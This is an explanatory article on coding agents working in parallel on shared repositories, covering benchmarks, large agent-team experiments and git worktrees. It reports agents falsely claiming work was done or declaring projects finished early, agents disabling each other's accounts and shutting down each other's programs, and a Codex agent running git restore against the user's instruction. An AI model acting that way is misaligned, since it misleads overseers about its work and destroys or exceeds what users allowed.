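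The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options itself. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake. If its code matched its report, a merge that kept both agents' lines would list `case_sensitive` twice with different defaults, which Python doesn't allow.

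Khatua and colleagues think the task would have succeeded if the first agent had sent a single message telling the second to write exactly `case_sensitive: bool = False`. That may be optimistic, because the first agent had already mentioned the right default. It would have been safer for the agents to agree that only one of them would edit the parameter list and the other would check the exact text.

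The agents focused on line numbers partly because the researchers told them to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges. The researchers did not tell them to agree on default values or behaviour. Different instructions might have produced better conversations, although Khatua and colleagues found that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains.

### Ignored warnings and broken promises

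Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

An agent has a wrong expectation when it has been told what its partner is doing but works as though it hadn't. In one run, two agents were adding text patterns to the library Outlines. One warned in capital letters that there would be a merge conflict if its partner also added the pattern for GUIDs, a type of identifier. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the GUID pattern. The merged program kept the partner's version, which lacked the required curly braces, and the GUID tests failed.

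In one case of broken commitment, an agent promised to add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later reported that both were in place, but `max_batch_size` was missing after the merge. Its partner couldn't check the report because it couldn't open the first agent's container. In a simpler communication failure, one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both carried on with their own assumptions.

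Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training makes some of this worse. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful when a partner is working on a separate branch. This would explain the wrong expectations better than the broken promises.

In some successful runs, agents made much more precise agreements. Two agents working on Click, a library for command-line programs, divided the work by role, and one promised not to touch the part of the editor code the other was changing. In another run, one agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner agreed to insert its code after line 84. In a third, an agent offered two complete ways to divide the work, and its partner picked one. Such agreements were rare. They may also be easier to reach on easy tasks, so they didn't necessarily cause the success.

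### Claude Opus 4.8 and other 2026 models

All the models in CooperBench's published results date from 2025. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November on ParallACT, a similar benchmark with 155 pairs of tasks. In contradictory pairs, the tasks call for incompatible changes to the same code, so satisfying both takes a new design. In complementary pairs, each agent builds one side of a connection, such as a function or the code that calls it, so the agents must agree on names and data formats.

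The table gives success rates in percent. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The other columns are averages for three open-weight models, each run in two agent programs on all 155 pairs.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
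| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's task | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Newer models therefore still perform much worse when they work in parallel. The size of the drop can't be compared with CooperBench's, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs that require coordination. For example, they discarded contradictory pairs if git could merge the two reference solutions into a working program.

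Better individual work would not close the gap. When each Opus agent could test its code against the hidden tests for its own task, the pairs solved 38% of contradictory tasks, while a single agent with the tests solved 98%.

The messages had better content than those in CooperBench. On contradictory pairs, 88% of the Opus agents' conversations dealt with the disputed code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents had to check for messages themselves. They left about a third unread, and read fewer than a quarter before first editing the code. Late reading can't explain the failures in CooperBench, where messages arrive automatically.

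Giving each agent its partner's task description helped far more than messages alone. With the descriptions, 85% of the conversations on contradictory pairs settled which agent would own the disputed code. Runs where the agents settled on an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which solves the problem but removes the reason for having two agents.

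### Are separate containers to blame?

One objection to CooperBench is that its agents finish before their patches are merged and never see the result. Human programmers can read each other's commits while they work, and they fix whatever a merge breaks. CooperBench's scores measure whether two patches fit together at the first attempt, which is a harder test than whether a team would end up with a working program.

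The automatic repair is a poor substitute for a colleague who fixes the merge, because Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose a very small model that would resolve only trivial conflicts. ParallACT better shows what happens when agents can see each other's work. When the second agent started from its partner's finished code, without being told the partner's task, the success rate was close to that of one agent doing everything. This cost about the same as working in parallel, though the second agent had to wait for the first. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, also attribute failures between parallel agents to stale information, and compare those agents with ones that can see completed changes.

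The objection is therefore partly right, but separation alone doesn't explain the failures. In the later version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. ParallACT's agents, still in separate workspaces, also nearly matched a single agent once they knew each other's tasks. The problem also extends beyond merging code. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found that models that solve mazes well alone can do badly when they solve them together.

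Seeing another agent's edits can even increase the damage. When Mediratta and colleagues showed Opus agents the history of earlier edits as well as the current files, the share of hand-offs in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. The agents often mistook their predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it. OpenAI's Codex models had a similar problem when they encountered a user's edits.

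The current CooperBench software has an optional shared git server that lets agents fetch and merge each other's branches. This makes the test more like ordinary teamwork, but agents also have to use git well. The later version of the paper lists trouble with version control among the main causes of failure. *AgentRoom*, a small study of pairs of agents that shared live edits, found that the pairs abandoned fewer tasks but did not produce much better work on average.

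### Dividing the work in advance

The agents in both benchmarks have to discover that their tasks overlap. If one person is responsible for all the work, a manager can divide it beforehand. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, used an agent as the manager. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, a single agent scored 57.2. A managed team scored 63.3 when each agent had its own worktree, but only 55.5 when the agents shared one workspace and were told not to interfere with each other. The team with worktrees needed about 2.5 times as many steps as the single agent. The shared-workspace score is evidence against the idea that putting agents in one workspace would solve their problems.

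*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem and uses a planner that assigns agents separate parts of the code and decides the merge order. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a system in which agents must claim code before they change it. A trial on 30 CooperBench pairs is planned. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) stored a shared log of tasks and claims in git, which cut the share of work that duplicated a teammate's task from 78% to 0%.

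These methods prevent duplicated work and simultaneous edits. They are less useful when two features require changes to the same line, as in the Jinja task. A planner can make the agents take turns, but the second agent still has to understand and preserve the first one's change.

Splitting a task between agents may also be a mistake. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams did better than single agents on tasks where single agents struggled, and worse where single agents did well. But when two people give separate instructions to their own agents, nobody chose to split the work, and the agents have to handle the overlap.

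### Training agents to cooperate

The researchers behind CooperBench recommend training that rewards coordination as well as good code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). Several groups have trained models for parts of this:

- *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) had small models practise with copies of themselves and rewarded the information they shared. All three models improved on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. On one that required combining facts from different documents, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 8.2 points.
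- *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a planner whose plans other agents turn into code. The benefit of working together grew during training for all three models.
- *CoEvoke* (2026) trained a model to check other agents' repairs. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.8% to 32.4%, although the agents that wrote the repairs had no extra training.

These results suggest that models can learn to inform, guide and check one another, but none shows that agents can learn to edit the same code at the same time without spoiling each other's work. CooperBench and ParallACT could supply tasks for training this skill, since both can score the combined program automatically.

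But rewarding joint success would have drawbacks. Suppose both agents receive 1 if the merged code passes every test and 0 otherwise. If one agent breaks a promise, its careful partner also gets 0, which adds the same kind of noise as a simulated colleague's mistakes. The agents might also learn to share their task descriptions and let one of them do all the work, because a single agent succeeds more often than two. A designer could prevent this by also rewarding speed, or by making the tasks too large for one agent to finish in time.

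## Large teams of agents on one repository: experiments at Anthropic and Cursor

Pairs of agents did badly in CooperBench, yet in early 2026 Anthropic and the code editor company Cursor each reported that much larger teams had written whole programs in a single repository. Unlike CooperBench's pairs, a team that works for a week can keep repairing what it breaks. Neither company compared its team with a single agent on the same budget, and both sell the tools they were testing, so their accounts are better evidence of what went wrong and how the companies dealt with it than of how much using a team helps.

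### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and this one was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The team had no manager, and its members could not send each other messages. Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the repository, and they exchanged their work through a central copy. Every agent repeated the same cycle:

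1. It claims a task by adding a text file with the task's name, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. It works on the task in its own copy.
3. It pulls (downloads) the other agents' changes from the central copy, merges them with its own, pushes (uploads) the result and removes the text file.
4. A new session starts in a fresh container and picks the next task.

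The text file is a lock, but git enforces it by a kind of optimistic concurrency control. Git refuses a push if the central copy contains commits that the agent doesn't have, so if two agents claim the same task, the slower one's push fails. That agent then pulls, finds the other claim and chooses another task. The lock reserves only the task, not the files, so agents with different tasks could still change the same lines. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them.

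This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons, because each agent could take a different test. After the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite. The agents then started on the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini doesn't explain why the locks failed to prevent this. One possibility is that two agents described the same bug in different words, which a lock based on a file's name can't detect.

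Carlini solved the problem by changing the tests to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent gave some of the files back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the bug's location. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files.

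The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler, written in 100,000 lines of Rust, that can build Linux for three families of processors. The compiler still needs GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

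Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every commit, but his attempts to remove the remaining limitations still frequently broke working features. He also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, because language models often reimplement functions that already exist in a project.

### Why twenty agents did the work of three

Cursor began with agents of equal standing, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). They coordinated through a shared file that listed who was doing what, which an agent had to lock before updating. Some agents held the lock too long or did not release it, some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, which Lin published a month later, puts the output at that of one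 to three agents.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task takes an agent 60 minutes and the agent holds the lock for 20 of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team can finish at most three tasks an hour, which is what three agents would achieve without waiting. In a team of twenty, each agent gets the lock once every 400 minutes. It works for 60 minutes and waits for 340, or 85% of the time.

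If each agent holds the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the team can't produce more than 1/f agents would if they never had to wait. For twenty agents to produce their full output, f must be 5% or less, and in practice well below that, because they ask for the lock at irregular intervals. An output of two or three agents corresponds to an f between a third and a half. Changing one line in a list should take seconds, so these figures fit Lin's observation that agents kept the lock far longer than necessary. Carlini's agents avoided the queue because each task had its own lock, and an agent that found a task taken chose another instead of waiting.

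Cursor then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which Lin found simpler and more robust. An agent whose write was rejected presumably lost little work, since it only had to reread a short list, whereas the agents that Lyu and colleagues tested had to restart a whole task.

But neither method determined which agents should do the difficult work. Lin's agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a complete feature. They worked for long periods without making progress. A small change is less likely to conflict with another agent's, so caution could help each agent while delaying the project. Carlini's agents also had equal standing, but they finished a compiler. His test suite gave them a long list of well-defined tasks, which may be why they didn't stall.

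### Planners that don't code and workers that don't plan

In Cursor's next version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor led the workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin then let the executor plan continuously as well. With so many duties, the executor sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself or declared the project finished too early.

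In the final design, a planner is responsible for the goal and creates tasks but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide its part again. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the task, so the planner can adjust the next steps.

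Cursor used planner and worker agents to build a web browser. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, with hundreds of workers pushing to the same branch. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. In an interview with Willison, Lin said that most commits had no merge conflicts because the system divided the tasks well.

Cursor also removed two safeguards that a human team might consider essential. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck for the same reason as the lock. The other was a rule that every commit had to be free of errors. A single typo could halt the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way, much as Carlini's agents did with the kernel bug. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors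 and suggests cleaning them up on a separate branch before release.

The browser was large, but Lin later described it in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

### How conflicts grow with the team

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Two agents form one pair, 16 form 120, and 200 form 19,900. If each pair has a 1% chance of a conflict, a team of 16 would have an average of about one conflict and a team of 200 about 199. The larger team has 12.5 times as many agents but, on average, about 166 times as many conflicts.

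The number of failed merges grows more slowly, because git combines changes one after another. If n agents rewrite the same lines, the first version merges cleanly and each of the other n − 1 causes a conflict. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* found exactly this pattern in scripted tests with 2 to 32 agents. Warning agents about overlaps made no difference, because the warnings arrived after the edits. A planner that never scheduled overlapping edits at the same time prevented all conflicts. Because the agents followed a script, the tests show what good scheduling can achieve, but not how well a language model would predict the overlaps.

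Dividing the project reduces the number of pairs of agents that can collide. If 200 agents form 20 groups of ten, each with its own part of the code, there are 45 pairs in each group and 900 in total. The benefit depends on the parts being separate, since a change to a function that all groups use can still affect every agent.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Open-source projects often have no planner to keep agents' work separate. On the hosting site GitHub, agents usually submit their work as pull requests, proposals to merge one branch into another, usually the main one. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started with 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that nobody had merged. They could run the merge for 107,026 of these, and 27.67% produced a textual conflict. The rate was about 15% for GitHub's Copilot and 32% for OpenAI's Codex. It rose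 with the size of the change, from 9.9% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly a third for those that changed around 50 to 200.

This conflict rate covers only agents' pull requests that weren't merged. The sample leaves out merged ones, which made up about 85% of the original collection, because git doesn't preserve conflicts resolved before the merge. An abandoned pull request also develops conflicts as the project changes, even if it had none when the agent submitted it. An earlier study cited by Ogenrwot and Businge attributed only slightly more than 1% of rejections to merge conflicts, so neglect may have caused many of the conflicts, rather than the other way round. There is no matching sample of pull requests by people, so the figures can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than human programmers do.

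Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, collected 33,596 pull requests by AI agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. Xu and colleagues selected 747 overlapping pairs, one per repository, and could merge the two pull requests with git in 716 of them.

| Who wrote the pair | Pairs tested | Pairs with a textual conflict |
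|---|---|---|
| The same agent product | 601 | 19.8% |
| Two different products | 115 | 41.7% |

The conflicts often involved whole files rather than edits to the same lines. About 27% arose because one pull request deleted a file that the other had changed, and 15% because both created a file with the same name but different contents.

The difference between the two rows may have little to do with mixing products. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared the two types of pair within the same 60 repositories and found conflict rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. With so few cases, chance could explain that gap (p = 0.078). Repositories that attract several products may also have more conflicts anyway.

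Both collections consist of work by older models. They also count only textual conflicts, so they miss semantic ones like the renamed `total_price` function. But a textual conflict may cause little trouble if an agent can resolve it, as Carlini's agents usually did.

### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

In June 2025, before either company's experiment, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". His first principle, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is that agents should share the full record of their work, because an agent can misunderstand its subtask if it receives only a short message about it. His second is that actions involve unstated decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

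In Yan's example, one agent makes the background for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. Neither sees what the other is doing, so the two parts may not match. *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, by harryfloyd, explains that giving both agents the full task description doesn't solve the problem, because the description leaves many choices open. In a later conversation, reported in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan argued that a single agent with well-managed context can often do better than several.

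Cosine, a competitor, replied in *You Should Build Multi-Agents* that dismissing multi-agent systems was like dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison helps Cosine less than it seems to, because programs benefited from extra cores only where programmers could divide the work and control access to shared memory. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found some common ground between Cognition and Anthropic, which had built a team of research agents. According to Plushcap's summary, LangChain argued that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. This fits the problems in shared repositories, where two agents can read the same file without affecting each other.

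About ten months after the original post, Cognition said that a narrower type of team works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes ("writes stay single-threaded"). In one example, a second agent reviews the code. ZenML reports that Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe.

Cognition's products go beyond this rule. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, March 2026) introduced a coordinator that splits a large job among several copies of Devin, each in its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between them. Suggested uses include rewriting components across a whole codebase in independent batches. In that case, several agents write at the same time, though on separate copies of the code.

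Cursor's experience supports Yan's diagnosis better than his remedy. Conflicting decisions were a serious problem in its teams too, but hundreds of workers could write in parallel once planners made the important decisions for them.

### Newer teams, and the rules around them

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner used 64 copies of Claude to translate Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents had separate files to translate but at first shared a working directory, and two minutes after starting they were undoing each other's work. According to Sumner's account, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, one agent ran `git stash`, which puts aside uncommitted changes to the files that git tracks, including other agents' changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which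 restores them, and then one ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards them.

Bun's repository was too large for 64 worktrees to fit on the disk, so Sumner had Claude add a rule to the agents' instructions that allowed only git commands that commit a specific file. He later used four worktrees with 16 agents in each. The agents translated 535,496 lines in a project that took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. According to Anthropic, Bun's existing tests all passed before the merge, but 19 regressions were found afterwards and have since been fixed. Under Anthropic's guide for such projects, only one process may rebuild the program. It combines the agents' patches, rebuilds once and runs the affected tests.

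Cursor's newer experiment is more informative about rules because Cursor ran an old and a new version of its system with the same models, task and time limit. The post about the experiment appeared on 20 July 2026, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). The agents had to rebuild SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. After four hours, the new system's databases correctly answered 73% to 85% of the queries in a test suite the agents had never seen, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's databases.

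Lin had found that workers were bad at resolving conflicts with each other: they either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. In the new system, a neutral agent resolves these conflicts. Planners must ensure that no two parts of the project make the same design decision, and they record their decisions in shared documents. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up.

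With the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it, less than two hours in. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours, partly because it made far fewer commits. The old system made 68,000 commits, about one for every conflict, at roughly 70 times the new system's pace. If the new system kept committing at its early pace, it could still have had about one conflict for every two commits. In the old run, 1,173 agents changed the most contested file, which caused 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the worst file in the new run.

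Since both versions used the same models, training can't explain the improvement. Lin had written in February that nobody had explicitly trained the models to work as planners and workers. He now suggests, as future research, training agents to write useful notes for their successors. Sumner also relied on instructions and a division of files.

Rules about roles don't always help, however. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported on teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared repository. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference, but the choice of model made a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a shrinking share of their pull requests as the teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent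 stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files, though all the games, including its own, were bad. Sonnet 5's training may explain the difference, but Anthropic doesn't identify a cause.

In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. Identical models in identical situations tend to make the same choice, so they may collide more often than they would if they chose independently.

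In another Anthropic experiment, no planner had divided the work, and the agents had conflicting instructions. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same server program into a different language, without knowing about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

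## Git worktrees: giving each agent its own copy of the files

The agents that translated Bun undid each other's work because they shared one directory. Git worktrees, available since 2015, can prevent this by giving each agent separate files and a separate branch in the same repository. According to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?*, few developers used worktrees until AI led them to run many sessions in parallel. Even with separate worktrees, agents on one computer share its databases, its network ports and almost everything else outside the project folder.

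### One history, several directories

A Git repository keeps its commits and branches in the `.git` folder. People and agents edit the working files, which start as a copy of one commit. Each set of working files has an index, which lists the changes that will go into the next commit, and a HEAD, which records the branch or commit that is checked out.

A new worktree has its own working files, index and HEAD, but shares the original repository's object store. According to Git's manual, it contains a small file that points back to that repository. A commit made in one worktree is therefore immediately available in all the others, while uncommitted edits stay in their own worktree.

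Only a few commands are needed. Suppose an agent has to add discount codes to an online shop:

1. `git worktree add ../shop-discounts -b discounts main` creates a directory next to the project, with a new branch called `discounts` that starts from `main`.
2. The agent works in the new directory and commits its changes as usual.
3. `git merge discounts`, run in the original directory, brings the agent's commits into `main`.
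4. `git worktree remove ../shop-discounts` deletes the directory. Git refuses if this would delete modified files or new files that nobody has committed, unless the user adds `--force`.
5. `git branch -d discounts` deletes the branch. Step 4 leaves it in place, as Nous Research reminds users of its Hermes agent.

By default, Git won't check out the same branch in two worktrees. A branch is a name for its latest commit. If two directories were on `main` and an agent committed in the first, the name would move to the new commit while the second directory still held the old files. The next commit from the second directory would silently undo the first agent's change, which is a lost update.

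A full clone copies the store as well, and a container can also separate the running programs.

| | Worktree | Full clone | Container with its own clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Commits and branches | Shared | Exchanged by push and pull | Exchanged by push and pull |
| Ports and running programs | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Local database | Shared | Shared | Separate if it runs in the container |
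| Software needed | Git | Git | Git and a container system such as Docker |

The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler used the arrangement in the last column.

### What the tools do by default

Coding tools differ in whether an agent gets a worktree without anyone asking for it.

| Tool | When an agent works in a worktree |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | If the user starts it with `--worktree` or asks for one |
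| Claude Code subagents | If the user asks, or the subagent's definition includes `isolation: worktree` |
| Claude Code sessions started from its agent view | By default, before the first edit |
| Cursor | If the user starts an agent in one, moves it there or uses a worktree command |
| Codex app, ordinary threads | If the user selects Worktree instead of Local |
| Codex app, scheduled automations | By default, in projects that use git |
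| GitHub Copilot app | By default |

In Claude Code, a subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. According to Anthropic, the `/batch` command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree. For the desktop app, Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* stated in September 2026 that every new session automatically gets a worktree, but Anthropic's quick-start guide calls this optional.

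Cursor's `/best-of-n` command gives several models the same task, each in its own worktree, so the user can choose the best result. Cursor's *Worktrees* notes that the command doesn't merge anything.

According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the Codex app creates its worktrees without a branch, a state git calls a detached HEAD. This lets several agents start from the same commit without filling the project with branches. The user can create a branch later or choose "Hand off", which moves the conversation and its code into the user's own directory. Codex's command-line version gained code for managing worktrees in September 2026. Before that, users had to write their own scripts, as *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* (2026) describes, and clear inherited settings such as `GIT_DIR`, which can direct a git command to the wrong repository.

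A worktree is an ordinary folder, so git doesn't stop an agent from editing files outside it. Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing the original directory and rejects git commands aimed there. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so an agent could still copy a file into the original directory with `cp`. Cursor, by contrast, replaced 12,000 lines of worktree code with 200 lines of instructions to the agent, according to a talk by David Gomes reported in AI Engineer's *Replacing Cursor’s worktree machinery with Markdown* (2026). This made the feature easier to maintain, but Cursor no longer enforces the boundary between directories.

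Automatic cleanup brings back the risk of deleting somebody's work. Codex keeps the 15 most recent of the worktrees it manages and saves a snapshot before it deletes one. Claude Code's periodic cleanup skips worktrees with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits. Cursor keeps the 25 newest worktrees on the whole machine, and its cleanup can also delete worktrees the user created by hand.

Anthropic has also fixed a bug in worktree removal that resembles the accident with the 48,218 files. On Windows, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.205 could follow a link inside a worktree and delete the folder it pointed to. Newer versions delete only the link.

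### Two agents on one laptop

Suppose agent A is adding discount codes to the shop in one worktree while agent B adds a delivery form in another. The shop runs as a local web server on port 3000 (a port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program) and keeps its data in a local database called `shop_dev`. The port number and the database's address are in a file called `.env`, which git ignores because it also contains passwords.

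1. A new worktree has no `.env`, so a setup script copies the original into both worktrees. Both agents now have the same port and the same database.
2. Both agents edit `checkout.js`. Each changes its own copy, so neither overwrites the other.
3. Agent A runs a migration that renames the database column `price` to `list_price`. Agent B's code still asks for `price`, so its tests start failing although nobody has changed its files.
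4. Agent B runs a migration that adds a column for the delivery date. The database now matches neither branch.
5. Agent A starts its server on port 3000. Agent B tries to start its own server and gets an error because the port is taken.
6. Agent B finds that something is answering on port 3000 and tests its work there. It has reached agent A's server, which doesn't have the delivery form.

Agent B may conclude that its form is broken and rewrite correct code. Or it may check only that the checkout page loads, get a normal response and report success for code it never ran. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* argues that this is more dangerous for agents than for people, because a person would notice that the page looks wrong. Agents also run such tests often. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Claude checks its changes after every edit by default, and in most cases starts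 the server itself.

Agent B could also free the port by stopping agent A's server. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of a model working on one server program, the agents took this kind of interference for deliberate obstruction and retaliated.

One of Cursor's example worktree setups installs the dependencies, copies `.env` from the original directory and runs the database migrations. If that file contains the address of a local database, the migrations for every new worktree will change that same database.

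| Separate in each worktree | Shared |
|---|---|
| Project files and uncommitted edits | Commits, branches and stashed changes |
| The index and HEAD | Git's configuration, by default |
| Dependencies installed inside the directory | Caches elsewhere on the computer |
| The copy of `.env` | The ports, databases and accounts listed in `.env` |

A repository's worktrees share one stash. If agent A puts its edits aside with `git stash` and agent B then runs `git stash pop` in another worktree, agent B gets agent A's edits. Worktrees alone would therefore not have prevented every mix-up in the Bun project.

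Claude Code's worktrees also share permissions. If the user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval normally applies in every worktree of the repository, and it remains after that first worktree is removed.

### Conflicts wait until the merge

In the earlier example of a settings file, the agent saved an old copy and wiped out the user's new timeout. Separate worktrees would keep both edits. The file starts with a timeout of 30 and 3 retries. The user changes the timeout to 60 in one worktree, and the agent changes the retries to 5 in the other. At the merge, git compares both versions with the original. It normally reports a conflict when two branches change neighbouring lines, so someone has to look at both edits and can choose a timeout of 60 and 5 retries.

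The two edits still conflict, but nobody loses work without noticing. According to tianpan.co, worktrees have two further benefits. If the tests fail in the agent's worktree, the agent's change is the likely cause, and the finished branch gives a reviewer one set of changes to examine.

Separate directories also protect unfinished work better than instructions do. tianpan.co reports that OpenAI's Codex extension ran `git restore` on several files after the user had told it never to touch git, destroying uncommitted edits. If the agent had been working in its own worktree, it would have destroyed only its own edits.

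A worktree is familiar to an agent trained in isolated containers, because the files change only when the agent changes them. This prevents stale reads of single files, but the whole copy gradually goes out of date. If a colleague renames a function on `main` after the agent starts, the agent can keep writing calls to the old name, and the merge may produce a semantic conflict.

### When one task needs another agent's code

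Marcus, a system that runs several coding agents on one project, has to handle tasks that build on each other. In an example from Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* (2026), one agent builds a widget that shows the time and another has to test it. The second agent can't run its tests in a worktree that doesn't contain the widget.

Marcus merges each task as soon as it is finished:

1. The first agent builds the widget in its worktree and commits it to its own branch.
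2. Marcus validates the result. If validation fails, the agent keeps working and nothing is merged.
3. Marcus merges the branch into `main`. If there is a conflict, it cancels the merge and sends the agent back to resolve it.
4. The second agent merges `main` into its own worktree, which now contains the widget, and starts writing tests.

The second agent has to wait for step 3. Because all worktrees share one store, it could start earlier from the first agent's commits of unfinished work, but the first agent may still rename or delete what the second is using.

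Claude Code's worktrees normally start from the main branch on the server, so a subagent doesn't get commits that exist only on the user's computer. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` includes them. Codex also copies any uncommitted changes on the branch the user starts from.

If all merging waits until the end, the agent testing the widget has to guess how it will work. Late merging also lets a single change affect more tasks. Suppose four agents do five tasks each, and one of them renames a function in its first task. With a single merge at the end, the other three could complete all 15 of their tasks using the old name. If each task is merged when it's finished and the agents update their copies before starting the next one, only the three tasks already under way are at risk.

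Frequent merging requires more testing. If the full test suite takes 15 minutes, testing after each of the 20 tasks takes five hours, while testing after each of four final merges takes one hour. But when a test fails after a single task, that task is probably the cause, whereas a failure at the end could come from any of the 20.

The ParallACT results support merging early when tasks overlap. Agents given contradictory tasks did much better when the second agent started from the first one's finished code than when both worked in parallel and coordinated only through messages. But taking turns loses the time saved by working in parallel, so it makes sense mainly for tasks that depend on each other.

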